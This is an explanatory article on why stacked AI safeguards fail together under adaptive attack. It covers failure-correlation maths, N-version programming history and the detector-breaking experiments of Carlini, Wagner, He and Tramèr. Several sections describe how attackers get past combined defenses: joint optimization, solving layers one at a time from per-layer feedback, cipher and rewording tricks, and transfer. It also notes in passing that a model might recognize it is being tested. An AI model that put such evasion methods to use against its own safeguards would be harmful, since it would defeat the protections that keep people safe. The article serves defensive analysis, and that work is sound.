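# Why combined AI defenses can fail together under adaptive attack

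## What it means for defenses to fail independently

Defense in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards at once, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Operators of nuclear plants rely on it, and so do companies that build large AI models. A company may train its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, use a separate program to screen users' questions, and use another to screen the chatbot's answers. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent then has to get past all three. How much protection this provides depends on whether the requests that get past one safeguard also tend to get past the others.

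Each safeguard in a combined defense is a *layer*, and the layers together are a *stack*. A layer's *miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. An attack on the stack succeeds only when every layer misses the same case, which is called a *joint failure*. Some layers are *misuse safeguards*, which are meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous help. Others are *alignment checks*, which are tests, audits or monitors meant to reveal whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers justify stacking either kind in much the same way.

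### Attackers and what they know

Many layers are classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. One classifier might label a photograph "stop sign" or "speed limit sign", and another might label a message "harmful" or "harmless". Engineers fit a classifier to a large number of labeled examples rather than writing its rules by hand, and the fit leaves gaps that an attacker can exploit.

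An *adversarial example* exploits such a gap. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) defines it as an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it is close, by some measure of distance, to one the classifier gets right. For images, the distance is usually the total change to the pixels, which can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered images that made vision systems mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

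The counterpart for language models is the *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to help with requests it was trained to refuse. It may wrap the request in a story or add gibberish that an optimization program found by trial and error, and it doesn't have to look like an innocent prompt.

Some defenses try to make the model respond correctly despite the manipulation. A *detector* only flags an input as suspect so that the system can decline to process it. Detectors produce false alarms, which limits how strict a developer can make them.

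An attacker with *white-box* access knows the model's design, its internal parameters and the defenses around it, while one with *black-box* access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. He and colleagues also distinguish a *static adversary*, who uses existing attack methods without tailoring them to any defense, from an *adaptive adversary*, who knows which defenses are in place and designs the attack against them. They gave their adaptive adversary white-box access, but an attacker with only black-box access can also adapt, for example by learning that an output filter exists and rewording each request until the answer gets through.

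### The argument from multiplication

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the second layer does no worse on the requests that got past the first, it catches 90% of those too, and 1% of all harmful requests pass both. When layers fail independently like this, their joint miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates, so a third independent layer that also misses 10% would reduce the joint rate to 0.1%.

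*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that has a 0.01 probability of failing to ten techniques that each have a 0.1 probability of failing. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail at the same time, the chance is 0.1, and the developer would have been better off with the single technique.

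Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the same arithmetic to a language-model assistant, using rates they chose for illustration. The model refuses 60% of direct attempts to override its instructions, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. Multiplying the miss rates (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) gives 6% of attempts getting past all three layers. The two filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests. When any one layer can block a request, each new layer adds its own false alarms, so a developer cannot keep adding layers indefinitely to make up for weak ones.

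Companies tend to give the rationale for layering defenses without the numbers. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes layering defenses so that all of them would need to fail, and expects this to reduce the odds that "an alignment failure or adversarial attack will slip through all defenses". This weak claim is almost certainly true, because a second layer helps whenever it catches anything that the first one misses. A stronger claim would specify how much the second layer helps, and using the product rule to calculate that requires the layers to fail independently.

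The argument is usually illustrated with the Swiss cheese model, developed by James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. Each barrier between a hazard and its victim is a slice of cheese, the barrier's weaknesses are the holes, and harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes how the model is used in medicine, with holes that "open and close at random" and an emphasis on "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". This suits hospital accidents such as a wrong drug dose, but the model doesn't represent an attacker who deliberately searches for holes in an AI system's defenses.

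AI researchers have still adopted the Swiss cheese model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) treats it as another name for "defense in depth," and its experiments support combining defenses. It found that filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data resisted some attacks better when combined with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) warns that training a model to refuse more firmly may make it less vulnerable but doesn't add another layer of defense, and that practitioners sometimes mistake this improvement for defense in depth.

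### The exact rule for two layers

Independence is one special case of a rule that holds for any two layers. Let p₁ and p₂ be their miss rates on the same set of cases. Let φ (the Greek letter phi) be the *failure correlation*, the correlation between the two layers' yes-or-no failures. A φ of 0 means no linear association, and a φ of 1 means that the layers always fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the identity, which in the terms used here reads:

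joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + φ·√( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

The formula follows from the definition of a correlation and assumes nothing about how the layers work. Each layer scores 1 on a case it misses and 0 on a case it catches. The covariance of the two layers' scores equals the joint miss rate minus p₁·p₂, and the scores of a layer with miss rate p have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives φ, and rearranging gives the formula.

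If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, p₁·p₂ is 0.01 and √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) is 0.09, so their joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ, where φ is the correlation between their misses.

| Failure correlation φ | Joint miss rate | Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation (φ) of 0.4, 4.6 times as many harmful cases pass both layers as multiplying their miss rates would give. The second layer is still worth having, since it cuts the miss rate from 10% to 4.6%. At a φ of 1, it contributes nothing. The correlation can also be negative, which is better than independence. At a φ of about −0.11, no harmful case passes both of these layers, because each catches everything that the other misses.

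When two layers have different miss rates, φ can be low even if their failures are completely dependent. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that φ cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. If a strong layer misses 2% of cases and a weak one misses 20%, including every case the strong one misses, the weak layer adds no protection, yet φ is only 0.29.

Pairwise correlations also do not determine how often three layers fail together. If three layers each miss 10% of cases and every pair has a φ of exactly 0, the share of cases that all three miss can be anywhere from 0% to 1%. Multiplying the three miss rates would give 0.1%.

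Shortcut formulas carry a similar risk. *CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for protecting government chatbots, acknowledges that independence is an idealization. It instead uses a "correlation factor" to interpolate between the miss rate expected under independence and that of the worst layer. For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, a factor of 0.4 gives a combined miss rate of about 2.5%, while a φ of 0.4 gives 4.6%. The factor and φ are different quantities, so someone who measured φ and used it as the factor would underestimate the combined miss rate by nearly half.

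Finally, the identity requires that both layers receive the same input. In a deployed stack, the layers often run in sequence, and a layer that rewrites the prompt changes the next layer's input.

### Why layers look independent

Developers seldom have a φ to put into the formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that people who recommend stacking defenses usually argue from how different the defenses look, and the most common argument is that they work in different ways. *CivicShield* draws its seven layers from five fields, including cryptography and aviation safety, and infers that the layers have little in common. He et al. describe two image defenses that were paired for a similar reason. One removes small changes to many pixels, and the other removes large changes to a few. This is a sensible way to choose what to build, but it doesn't measure φ. *CivicShield* acknowledges that three of its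 layers depend on the meaning of a message, and that an attack that gets past one of them may get past the other two. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the layer that looked least like the rest was a simple statistic on unusual characters and words, with no neural network. At its chosen setting, it blocked none of the harmful prompts, so its difference from the other layers added no protection.

A developer may also expect two defenses to fail independently because different teams built them, such as a classifier bought from an outside vendor and another trained in-house. This assumption has held up poorly in ordinary software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that programs written by different people to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tests whether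 AI judges from different vendors fail independently instead of assuming that they do.

Test records contain data only about the attacks that were tested. Suppose past tests show that an input classifier catches one family of jailbreaks and an output classifier catches another. The two then compensate for each other's misses on those jailbreaks, but the records don't show whether they would do so on attacks that neither has met. And if each classifier was tested on a different set, no case has results for both, so nobody can compute φ. Two layers that each miss 5% of a common set of cases could both miss the same case anywhere from 0% to 5% of the time. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 0.25%, but the rates alone give no reason to prefer that figure to any other in the range.

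### The attacker chooses the cases

A more basic problem is that a layer's miss rate, which the formula takes as an input, depends on both the layer and the set of cases used to measure it. People speak of the rate as if it were a fixed property of the layer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements show how much a layer's miss rate can depend on the form of the attack. They tested 100 harmful requests in three forms: plain, followed by a string of gibberish that an optimizer had produced, and wrapped in fluent sentences by a search program. One layer, a filter that blocks text which a language model rates as improbable, blocked all 100 requests with the gibberish and none of the fluent ones, at the same threshold. Another layer was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. On their main test model, it blocked 89% of the plain requests, 22% of those with the gibberish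 and none of the fluent ones. A separate guard model, which is a language model trained to judge whether text is harmful, blocked between 96% and 98% in all three forms. Results on one form alone would not have shown which layers would hold up on the others.

The failure correlation depends just as much on the cases. The filter caught every gibberish prompt, so φ between it and any other layer is undefined on those prompts.

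A developer can hope that future cases will resemble the test set when the threat is accidents or a static adversary, but not when the adversary adapts. Suppose a developer tests two layers on 1,000 harmful requests. Each layer misses 100 of them, and both miss the same 10, exactly as independence predicts, so the developer reports a joint miss rate of 1%. An attacker who finds one of those 10 requests has no reason to send the other 990. They will send the one that works, then variations on it, and both layers may miss nearly all of these requests. The identity still holds, but with p₁ and p₂ close to 1 instead of 0.1. The developer's 1% was a correct average over the test set, but the attacker is not sending that mix of requests.

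Stacks may still be useful against such an attacker. The 10 requests that pass the whole stack are harder to find than the 100 that pass a single layer, though how much harder depends on the obstacles to searching. The attacker may have only black-box access, or a provider may close their account after too many suspicious attempts. A stack could fail the product rule badly and still make attacks too difficult to be worthwhile, or satisfy the rule on every test set and be broken in an afternoon. Developers cannot tell which kind of stack they have built from miss rates on existing attacks. They need evidence of how much more effort it takes an attacker who knows the layers to find a case that passes all of them than to get past the strongest layer alone.

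## Theory of joint failure, from ordinary faults to deliberate attack

Engineers worked out most of the theory of joint failure for systems that nobody was attacking. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists proposed protecting critical software from its own bugs with *N-version programming*. Separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, the computer runs all the versions on the same input, and a vote decides the output. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the flaps and slats of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would fail independently.

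### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote 9 programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18, all from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that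 had already gone through several million tests.

Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been fewer than 130 joint failures. The test statistic was 100.5, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely have shared no failures.

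Some of the joint failures came from shared misconceptions. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. Other faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs triggered them.

The result started a long argument with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programs classroom work with too little testing, and expected that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical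 faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also noted that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and dictated algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

A NASA-led group that included one of Knight and Leveson's critics collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. The size of the effect is much less certain. Students wrote these programs, which were only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had used. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, though Lyu had been one of the critics. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*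 cites two 2026 repeats of the experiment with AI coding agents, both of which found substantial joint failure.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

### Why separately built layers miss the same cases

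Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if their authors never met. Their argument carries over to safety layers. Imagine all the layers that different developers might build to one specification, and let θ(x) (the Greek letter theta) be the share of those layers that would miss case x. Now pick two of the layers at random, so that the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. Each misses case x with probability θ(x), so both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives:

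joint miss rate = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average of θ(x), which is the expected miss rate of a single layer. The last step holds because the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The variance is positive whenever some cases are harder than others, so two separately built layers will then, on average, both miss the same case more often than the product rule predicts.

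Suppose 90% of cases are easy, and a layer misses each with probability 0.01. The other 10% are hard, and a layer misses each with probability 0.5.

- Miss rate of one layer: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%
- Joint miss rate under independence: 0.059² = 0.35%
- Actual joint miss rate: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%

The failure correlation φ is about 0.39, although the two layers fail independently within the easy cases and within the hard ones. The correlation appears because a case that the first layer misses is more likely to be hard. About 85% of the cases that get past the first layer are hard, and the second layer misses 43% of all the cases that reach it this way. The product rule's error grows as layers are added. Three layers jointly miss 1.25% of cases, about 60 times the rate expected under independence.

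Even small differences in difficulty between inputs matter when a system must be very reliable. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, no input causes more than 10% of the possible programs to fail, and a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If the failures were independent, a majority vote among 5 programs would push the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed differences in difficulty, it takes 17 programs.

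Voting is also more likely to produce a wrong majority as voters are added if the input defeats more than half of all possible programs. A stack in which any layer can block a case avoids this problem.

The result is an average over all the pairs developers might have built. Two particular layers may have no misses in common, so a developer still has to measure the pair they have. "Hard" means only that layers tend to miss the case. With alignment checks, a case could be hard because the model has recognized that it is being tested.

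### Building layers to differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that both versions come from the same pool. If developers build one layer by method A and the other by method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes:

joint miss rate = p_A·p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the cases that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. In the example above, both layers struggled with the same 10% of cases. If each struggled with a different 10%, their joint miss rate would fall below what independence would give, even though neither layer alone would be better than before.

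| Cases that are hard | Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10% for both layers | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| None harder than the rest | 5.9% | 0.35% |
| A different 10% for each layer | 5.9% | 0.11% |

One layer of each type is also guaranteed to have a joint miss rate no higher than the average of the rates for two A layers and two B layers. This follows from expanding (θ_A − θ_B)², whose average cannot be negative. A mixed pair can still do worse than two layers of the better method, because the weaker layer can add more joint misses than the variety removes. If method A misses each case with probability 0.01 and method B with probability 0.1, two A layers jointly miss 0.01% of cases, while a mixed pair misses 0.1%.

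Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, distinguish three ways to make layers differ. In *separation*, developers keep the layers and the people who build them apart, and can at best hope that the layers fail independently. *Forced diversity* requires teams to use different methods for the same job, which can make the layers' failures negatively correlated but doesn't guarantee it. In *tailored diversity*, designers know which threats tend to get past one layer and choose another that is especially strong against them. Buying a second classifier from an outside vendor is usually separation. Adding an output classifier because attackers are known to disguise their questions is closer to tailoring, since a disguised question may still produce a plainly dangerous answer.

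Developers can also lose diversity after building it into a system. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. A company that patches all its layers against the same list of known jailbreaks could face the same trade-off, because no layer is patched against attacks missing from the list.

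### From random faults to an opponent

Security specialists often object that probability doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a deliberate attack may still be uncertain for the defender, who doesn't know what will arrive or when. They apply the covariance formula to two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in, and recommend measuring each detector separately on each type of attack.

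Those measurements give an upper limit on the joint miss rate that holds even if the detectors' misses aren't independent. For any type of attack, the share that both detectors miss cannot exceed the share that the better one misses. In the example where each layer does poorly on a different 10% of cases, at least one layer misses only 1% of each type, so the joint miss rate is at most 1%, however an attacker changes the mix of types. If both layers do poorly on the same 10%, an attacker who sends only those cases raises the joint miss rate from 2.5% to 25%.

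This protection depends on the attacker choosing a type but not searching within it. An attacker who does search can do better. Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish the first discovery of a security hole from the burst of intrusions that may follow until someone fixes it.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call the set of inputs on which a program fails its *failure set*. A stack fails on the inputs that lie in the failure sets of all its layers. For accidental faults, the risk depends on how often the inputs in this overlap arise in use. Under attack, that frequency doesn't matter, and the stack fails if the overlap contains even one harmful input that the attacker can find and send. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which measures layers without an adaptive attacker, warns that a good score on its measure of independence does not protect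 against an attack aimed at the cases that every layer misses.

### What it costs to search

The attacker still has to find the overlap, and the simplest method is to keep trying. If each try has an independent 1% chance of passing the whole stack, the chance that at least one of 300 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Reducing the chance per try to 0.1% lowers this to about 26%, but 3,000 tries raise it to 95% again.

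This works only if the tries are independent, and often they are not. Suppose the 1% is an average over many different requests, where 2% of requests pass half the time and the rest never pass. An attacker who just keeps resending one particular request then has about a 2% chance of ever succeeding, however many times they try. An attacker does far better if they will accept any harmful answer, or if they can reword a request until it behaves like one of the 2%.

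Attackers can also succeed in far fewer tries if they can solve the layers one at a time. Suppose each of three layers lets through one candidate attack in 1,000, and the layers fail independently. An attacker who must pass all three at once, and learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded, needs about a billion tries (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). If the attacker can tell when an attempt passes each layer, and can solve the layers separately, the total falls to about 3,000 tries, or 1,000 per layer.

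Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar contrast for the 13 root servers that computers use to look up Internet addresses. An attacker who wants to control all 13 must do about 13 times the work of breaking into one if each has its own well-chosen password, but almost no extra work if they all run software with the same back door.

The figure of 3,000 tries rests on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker gets feedback from each layer. If the system returns the same refusal whichever layer blocks a request, the attacker learns little, but a refusal that arrives before the model starts to answer probably came from the input classifier. The attacker may also have a copy of a layer, or something similar, and can practice on it without sending the provider anything. Researchers have used a staged attack of this kind to break a pipeline of language-model safeguards.

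Second, the change that gets a prompt past one layer must still work after the attacker adds the changes needed for the others. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that it may not. The fluent wording that defeats their filter for improbable text does nothing against a classifier that judges meaning. An attacker might therefore be able to defeat each layer with a different prompt but not all of them with a single prompt.

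Staged attacks can still work, however, when solutions to the separate layers often interfere with each other. Suppose that a set of three separate solutions works in combination only 1% of the time. The attacker needs about 100 sets at 3,000 tries each, or 300,000 tries, which is still far fewer than a billion. In this example, solving the layers separately takes fewer tries than attacking them all at once unless fewer than about three combinations in a million work. A developer who relies on the billion-try figure needs to show that the layers conceal their individual decisions, or that solutions to them almost never combine.

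### Why one attack can pass several layers

If an attack on one layer also works on the next, the attacker does not need a separate attack for each. Attacks may transfer this way because the layers rely on the same features. A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones, including superficial signs such as certain words. Two classifiers trained on similar data may learn the same signs, and an attacker who removes them from a request gets past both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that models from different vendors often share much of their public training data, and it lists transferable attacks among the consequences of building two models from the same base.

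Most of the layers that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested had no training data in common, but all of them protected the same language model. They note that safety behavior in such models is concentrated in the first few words of the answer. They expect an input that pushes the model away from this behavior to make several other layers, such as a probe that reads the model's internal activity, more likely to fail as well. An attacker who finds a shared property of this kind can defeat all the layers with the effort needed to defeat one.

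A second explanation uses gradients. Suppose each layer gives its input a suspicion score and blocks anything above a threshold. The gradient of the score is the direction in which a small change to the input raises it fastest, so an attacker who knows only layer 1 makes a change of size ε in the opposite direction. Let α be the angle between the gradients of the two layers, and let |g₂| be the steepness of layer 2's score. Then:

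fall in layer 2's score ≈ ε · |g₂| · cos α

If the two layers' gradients are aligned, a change designed to lower layer 1's suspicion score lowers layer 2's as effectively as an attack designed for layer 2. If the gradients are at right angles, the change has almost no effect on layer 2's score, and at wider angles it raises that score. Attacks therefore transfer best when the gradients are closely aligned and layer 2's score is steep. Experiments on image classifiers have measured how well attacks transfer between real detectors.

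Two layers can be vulnerable to an attacker who knows both, even if attacks on layer 1 don't transfer to layer 2. If the layers' gradients are at right angles, the attacker can move in the direction halfway between the best directions for attacking each layer alone. This makes 71% (cos 45°) as much progress against each layer as a step of the same size aimed only at that layer. For k layers with all their gradients at right angles, the figure is 1/√k, which is 58% for three layers and 32% for ten. With two layers, some small change will lower both scores unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

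This calculation assumes that the scores change linearly with the input, which is reasonable only for small changes. It suits images better than text, because an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly, while the smallest possible change to text may be a whole word. A layer that reveals only "allowed" or "blocked" hides its gradient, although the attacker may be able to estimate it from many queries or from a similar model. Despite these limits, joint optimization can succeed where transfer fails, and tests that measure only transfer will not detect this.

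### When another layer helps

Adding a layer that only blocks inputs, without changing what the other layers see, cannot enlarge the set of inputs that every layer misses. Against an adaptive attacker, the layer helps to the extent that it blocks inputs the attacker would otherwise have found, or makes the ones that still get through harder to find.

The most useful layers put the attacker's aims in conflict. For example, an attacker might write a request in a cipher to get it past an input classifier. If the model can't read the cipher, the request fails even though it got past the classifier. If the model can read the cipher and reply in it, the conflict disappears, and the cipher may also get the answer past an output classifier. Adding another layer changes little unless that layer can read the cipher, which would restore the conflict. So a layer's value can change when the model behind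 it becomes more capable, even if the layer stays the same.

Limiting the number of tries also makes an added layer more valuable. Suppose a provider closes an account after 20 blocked requests. At a joint miss rate of 1%, an attacker with one account succeeds about 18% of the time. If another layer cuts the miss rate to 0.1%, the attacker succeeds about 2% of the time, so the chance of success falls by almost the same factor as the miss rate. This benefit lasts only while accounts are hard to get, because 15 accounts give the attacker 300 tries again.

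Finally, a new layer must not give the attacker a way to disable the others. In Littlewood and Strigini's server example, an intruder might corrupt one server in a way that subverts the whole set, so each additional server gives the intruder another place to break in. The same could happen in an AI system if one layer writes an assessment that the next layer relies on. An attacker who can manipulate the assessment has only one layer to defeat, so adding that layer may weaken the stack.

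## Experiments on image classifiers with combined defenses

The claim that combined defenses fail together under adaptive attack comes from research on image classifiers, mainly from experiments that He and colleagues ran in 2017. Images suit such experiments because an attacker with white-box access can compute how each pixel affects each layer and then adjust all the pixels at once. A defense's strength is also simple to measure by how much the attacker has to change a picture before the attack works. He and colleagues measured this *distortion* as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, where each value ranges from 0 to 1.

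Most of the experiments use two public collections of small images. MNIST contains 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Defenses often appear to work better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

### Ten detectors, attacked one at a time

He et al. built on an attack from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in which Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten detectors they tested, taken from seven recent papers. A classifier with a detector is already a two-layer defense, since the attacker has to fool the classifier and get past the detector. Some of the detectors had looked excellent. One, by Gong and colleagues, was a second neural network that learned to tell altered images from untouched ones, and it was 98% accurate on altered digits when the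 attacker didn't know it was there.

Carlini and Wagner defeated the detector by combining it with the digit classifier into a single classifier. The original classifier gives an image a score for each of the ten digits and picks the highest. They added an eleventh class, "detected", whose score is highest exactly when the detector flags the image. Then they ran an ordinary attack on the eleven-class classifier, targeting a wrong digit. An image classified as that digit fools the original classifier and evades the detector. The attack always succeeded, and it needed only about 10% more distortion than an attack on the original classifier alone.

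Attackers didn't need full access to the detector either. In a test of another detector, Carlini and Wagner trained two copies on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. On MNIST, 84% of the resulting images also got past the other copy, and distorting the images somewhat more raised this to 98%.

One detector held up much better than the rest. It runs an image through the network about 30 times, switches off a different random part of the network each time, and flags the image if the outputs vary. It still caught 60% of altered images against the eleven-class attack. Carlini and Wagner then fixed a number of these random versions of the network and searched for one image that fooled all of them. This worked 98% of the time, but on CIFAR-10 it took about five times as much distortion as an attack on the undefended classifier. People still couldn't see the change. Even so, this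 is the best sign in the early work that having to fool many networks at once can force an attacker to distort an image more.

Stacking can also make a detector reject unmodified images. Another of the ten detectors accepted an image only if every simple classifier in a series accepted it, and in Carlini and Wagner's test it rejected 92% of unmodified digits and 98% of unmodified color pictures.

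### Three combinations and a joint attack on each

Warren He and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini, asked whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. They sampled 100 test images from each dataset, excluded those the classifier already got wrong, and attacked the rest with full knowledge of the defenses. They defeated all three combinations they tested.

The attacks rely on joint optimization. A search program starts from the original picture and changes it step by step to reduce a single number:

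joint loss = distortion² + c · (penalties for the layers it has not yet fooled)

The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to fooling the layers relative to keeping the change small. The three attacks differ in how they turn a particular combination of defenses into penalties that a search program can reduce.

The first combination, *feature squeezing*, uses one filter that rounds colors to fewer levels and another that smooths each pixel using its neighbors. The system classifies the original image and both filtered versions, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Its designers had reported that it told altered images from untouched ones with 99.74% accuracy against a static adversary.

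Rounding is awkward for an attacker because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value where it was, which gives the search no gradient to follow. He and colleagues took gradients only from the original picture and the smoothed version. They kept those results that also happened to survive the rounding, and started again from many random points to find more of them. The attack produced a successful image for every picture, at these average distortions:

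| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Color rounding alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with the comparison | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On the digits, beating the combined defense took 23.3% more distortion than beating its stronger part alone. On the color pictures, it took less, which is odd because an extra check shouldn't make a defense easier to beat. The likely explanation is that the search missed smaller distortions that would have worked. An image that passes the combined scheme has to get nearly the same answer before and after color rounding, so it would usually beat color rounding alone as well. The 0.945 for color rounding alone is therefore probably more than an attacker needs. All the distortions in these experiments are upper limits, and a better search could lower any of them.

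The second combination has 21 classifiers: one generalist that handles all ten digits and two specialists for each digit. One specialist covers the digits that attacks most often turn that digit into, and the other covers the rest. The designers hoped that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once. To test this, He and colleagues picked a wrong digit at random for each picture and added up the penalties for the generalist and every specialist trained on that digit. In every case, all of those classifiers agreed on the wrong digit.

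The average distortion was 2.50, which is 81.2% more than an attack on a single classifier needs. The baseline is evidently the 1.38 from the squeezing experiments. If that attack could produce any wrong digit, it was easier than one that must produce a particular digit, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with the specialists.

The third combination most resembles a modern stack of safeguards, because it joins three detectors that nobody had designed to work together, and any of them can reject the image. He and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 only. Let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be the detectors' scores, each positive when that detector raises an alarm. The attack takes the largest of them and reuses the "detected" class:

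D = max(D₁, D₂, D₃)

score of "detected" = (D + 1) · (highest score among the ordinary classes)

The "detected" class scores highest whenever D is positive, so if any other class scores highest, D must be negative and none of the three detectors has flagged the image. An attacker can therefore treat the three detectors as one and run the old attack unchanged. The required distortion rose by about 60%, from 0.11 with no detectors to 0.18 with all three, but was still far too small for a person to notice. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and a distortion of 0.18 spread evenly over them would change each by less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

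### How much of this was transfer

He and colleagues suspected that the combination added so little because attacks transfer between detectors. They tested this by building attacks against one detector at a time and trying them on the other two. Gong's detector takes the image itself as input, Metzen's takes the activity of the classifier's inner layers, and Feinman's measures how unusual the activity of the last inner layer is.

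| Attack built against | Also fools Gong | Also fools Metzen | Also fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

These rates also limit how often an attacker could succeed by transfer alone. Attacks built against Metzen's detector pass Gong's 51% of the time and Feinman's 92% of the time, so between 43% and 51% of them pass both. For attacks built against Gong's detector, between 39% and 43% pass the other two. For attacks built against Feinman's, at most 18% do. Even with the best choice of detector, an attacker who relied on transfer would fail on about half the pictures, so transfer cannot fully explain why the combined defense fails. Joint optimization avoids these limits because it searches from the start for an image that passes all three detectors.

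The two highest rates may not reflect a shared weakness, because Carlini and Wagner had found that Feinman's detector did not work on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, it rated the altered picture as more normal than the original. A detector that misses nearly every attack will also miss attacks built against something else. In effect, the combination had two working detectors, both neural networks trained on altered images in much the same way. This makes the combination fairly easy to defeat, and the result would be better evidence if one of the three detectors had been strong.

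### Ensembles of classifiers

Three years later, most researchers who proposed new defenses were testing them with adaptive attacks before publishing. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got past all of them. Three of the thirteen were *ensembles*, which combine several classifiers' predictions for the same image into one.

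By this time researchers usually fixed the size of the attack in advance. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε (the Greek letter epsilon), and the defense's *robust accuracy* is the share of pictures that it still labels correctly. All three ensembles faced attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Ensemble | How its members differ | Claimed robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
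| Error-correcting codes | Each answers a different yes-or-no question about the label | 57% (ε = 0.031) | Under 5% (ε = 0.031) |
| ADP | Training rewards disagreement about the wrong labels | 48.4% (ε = 0.01) | 0% (ε = 0.01) |
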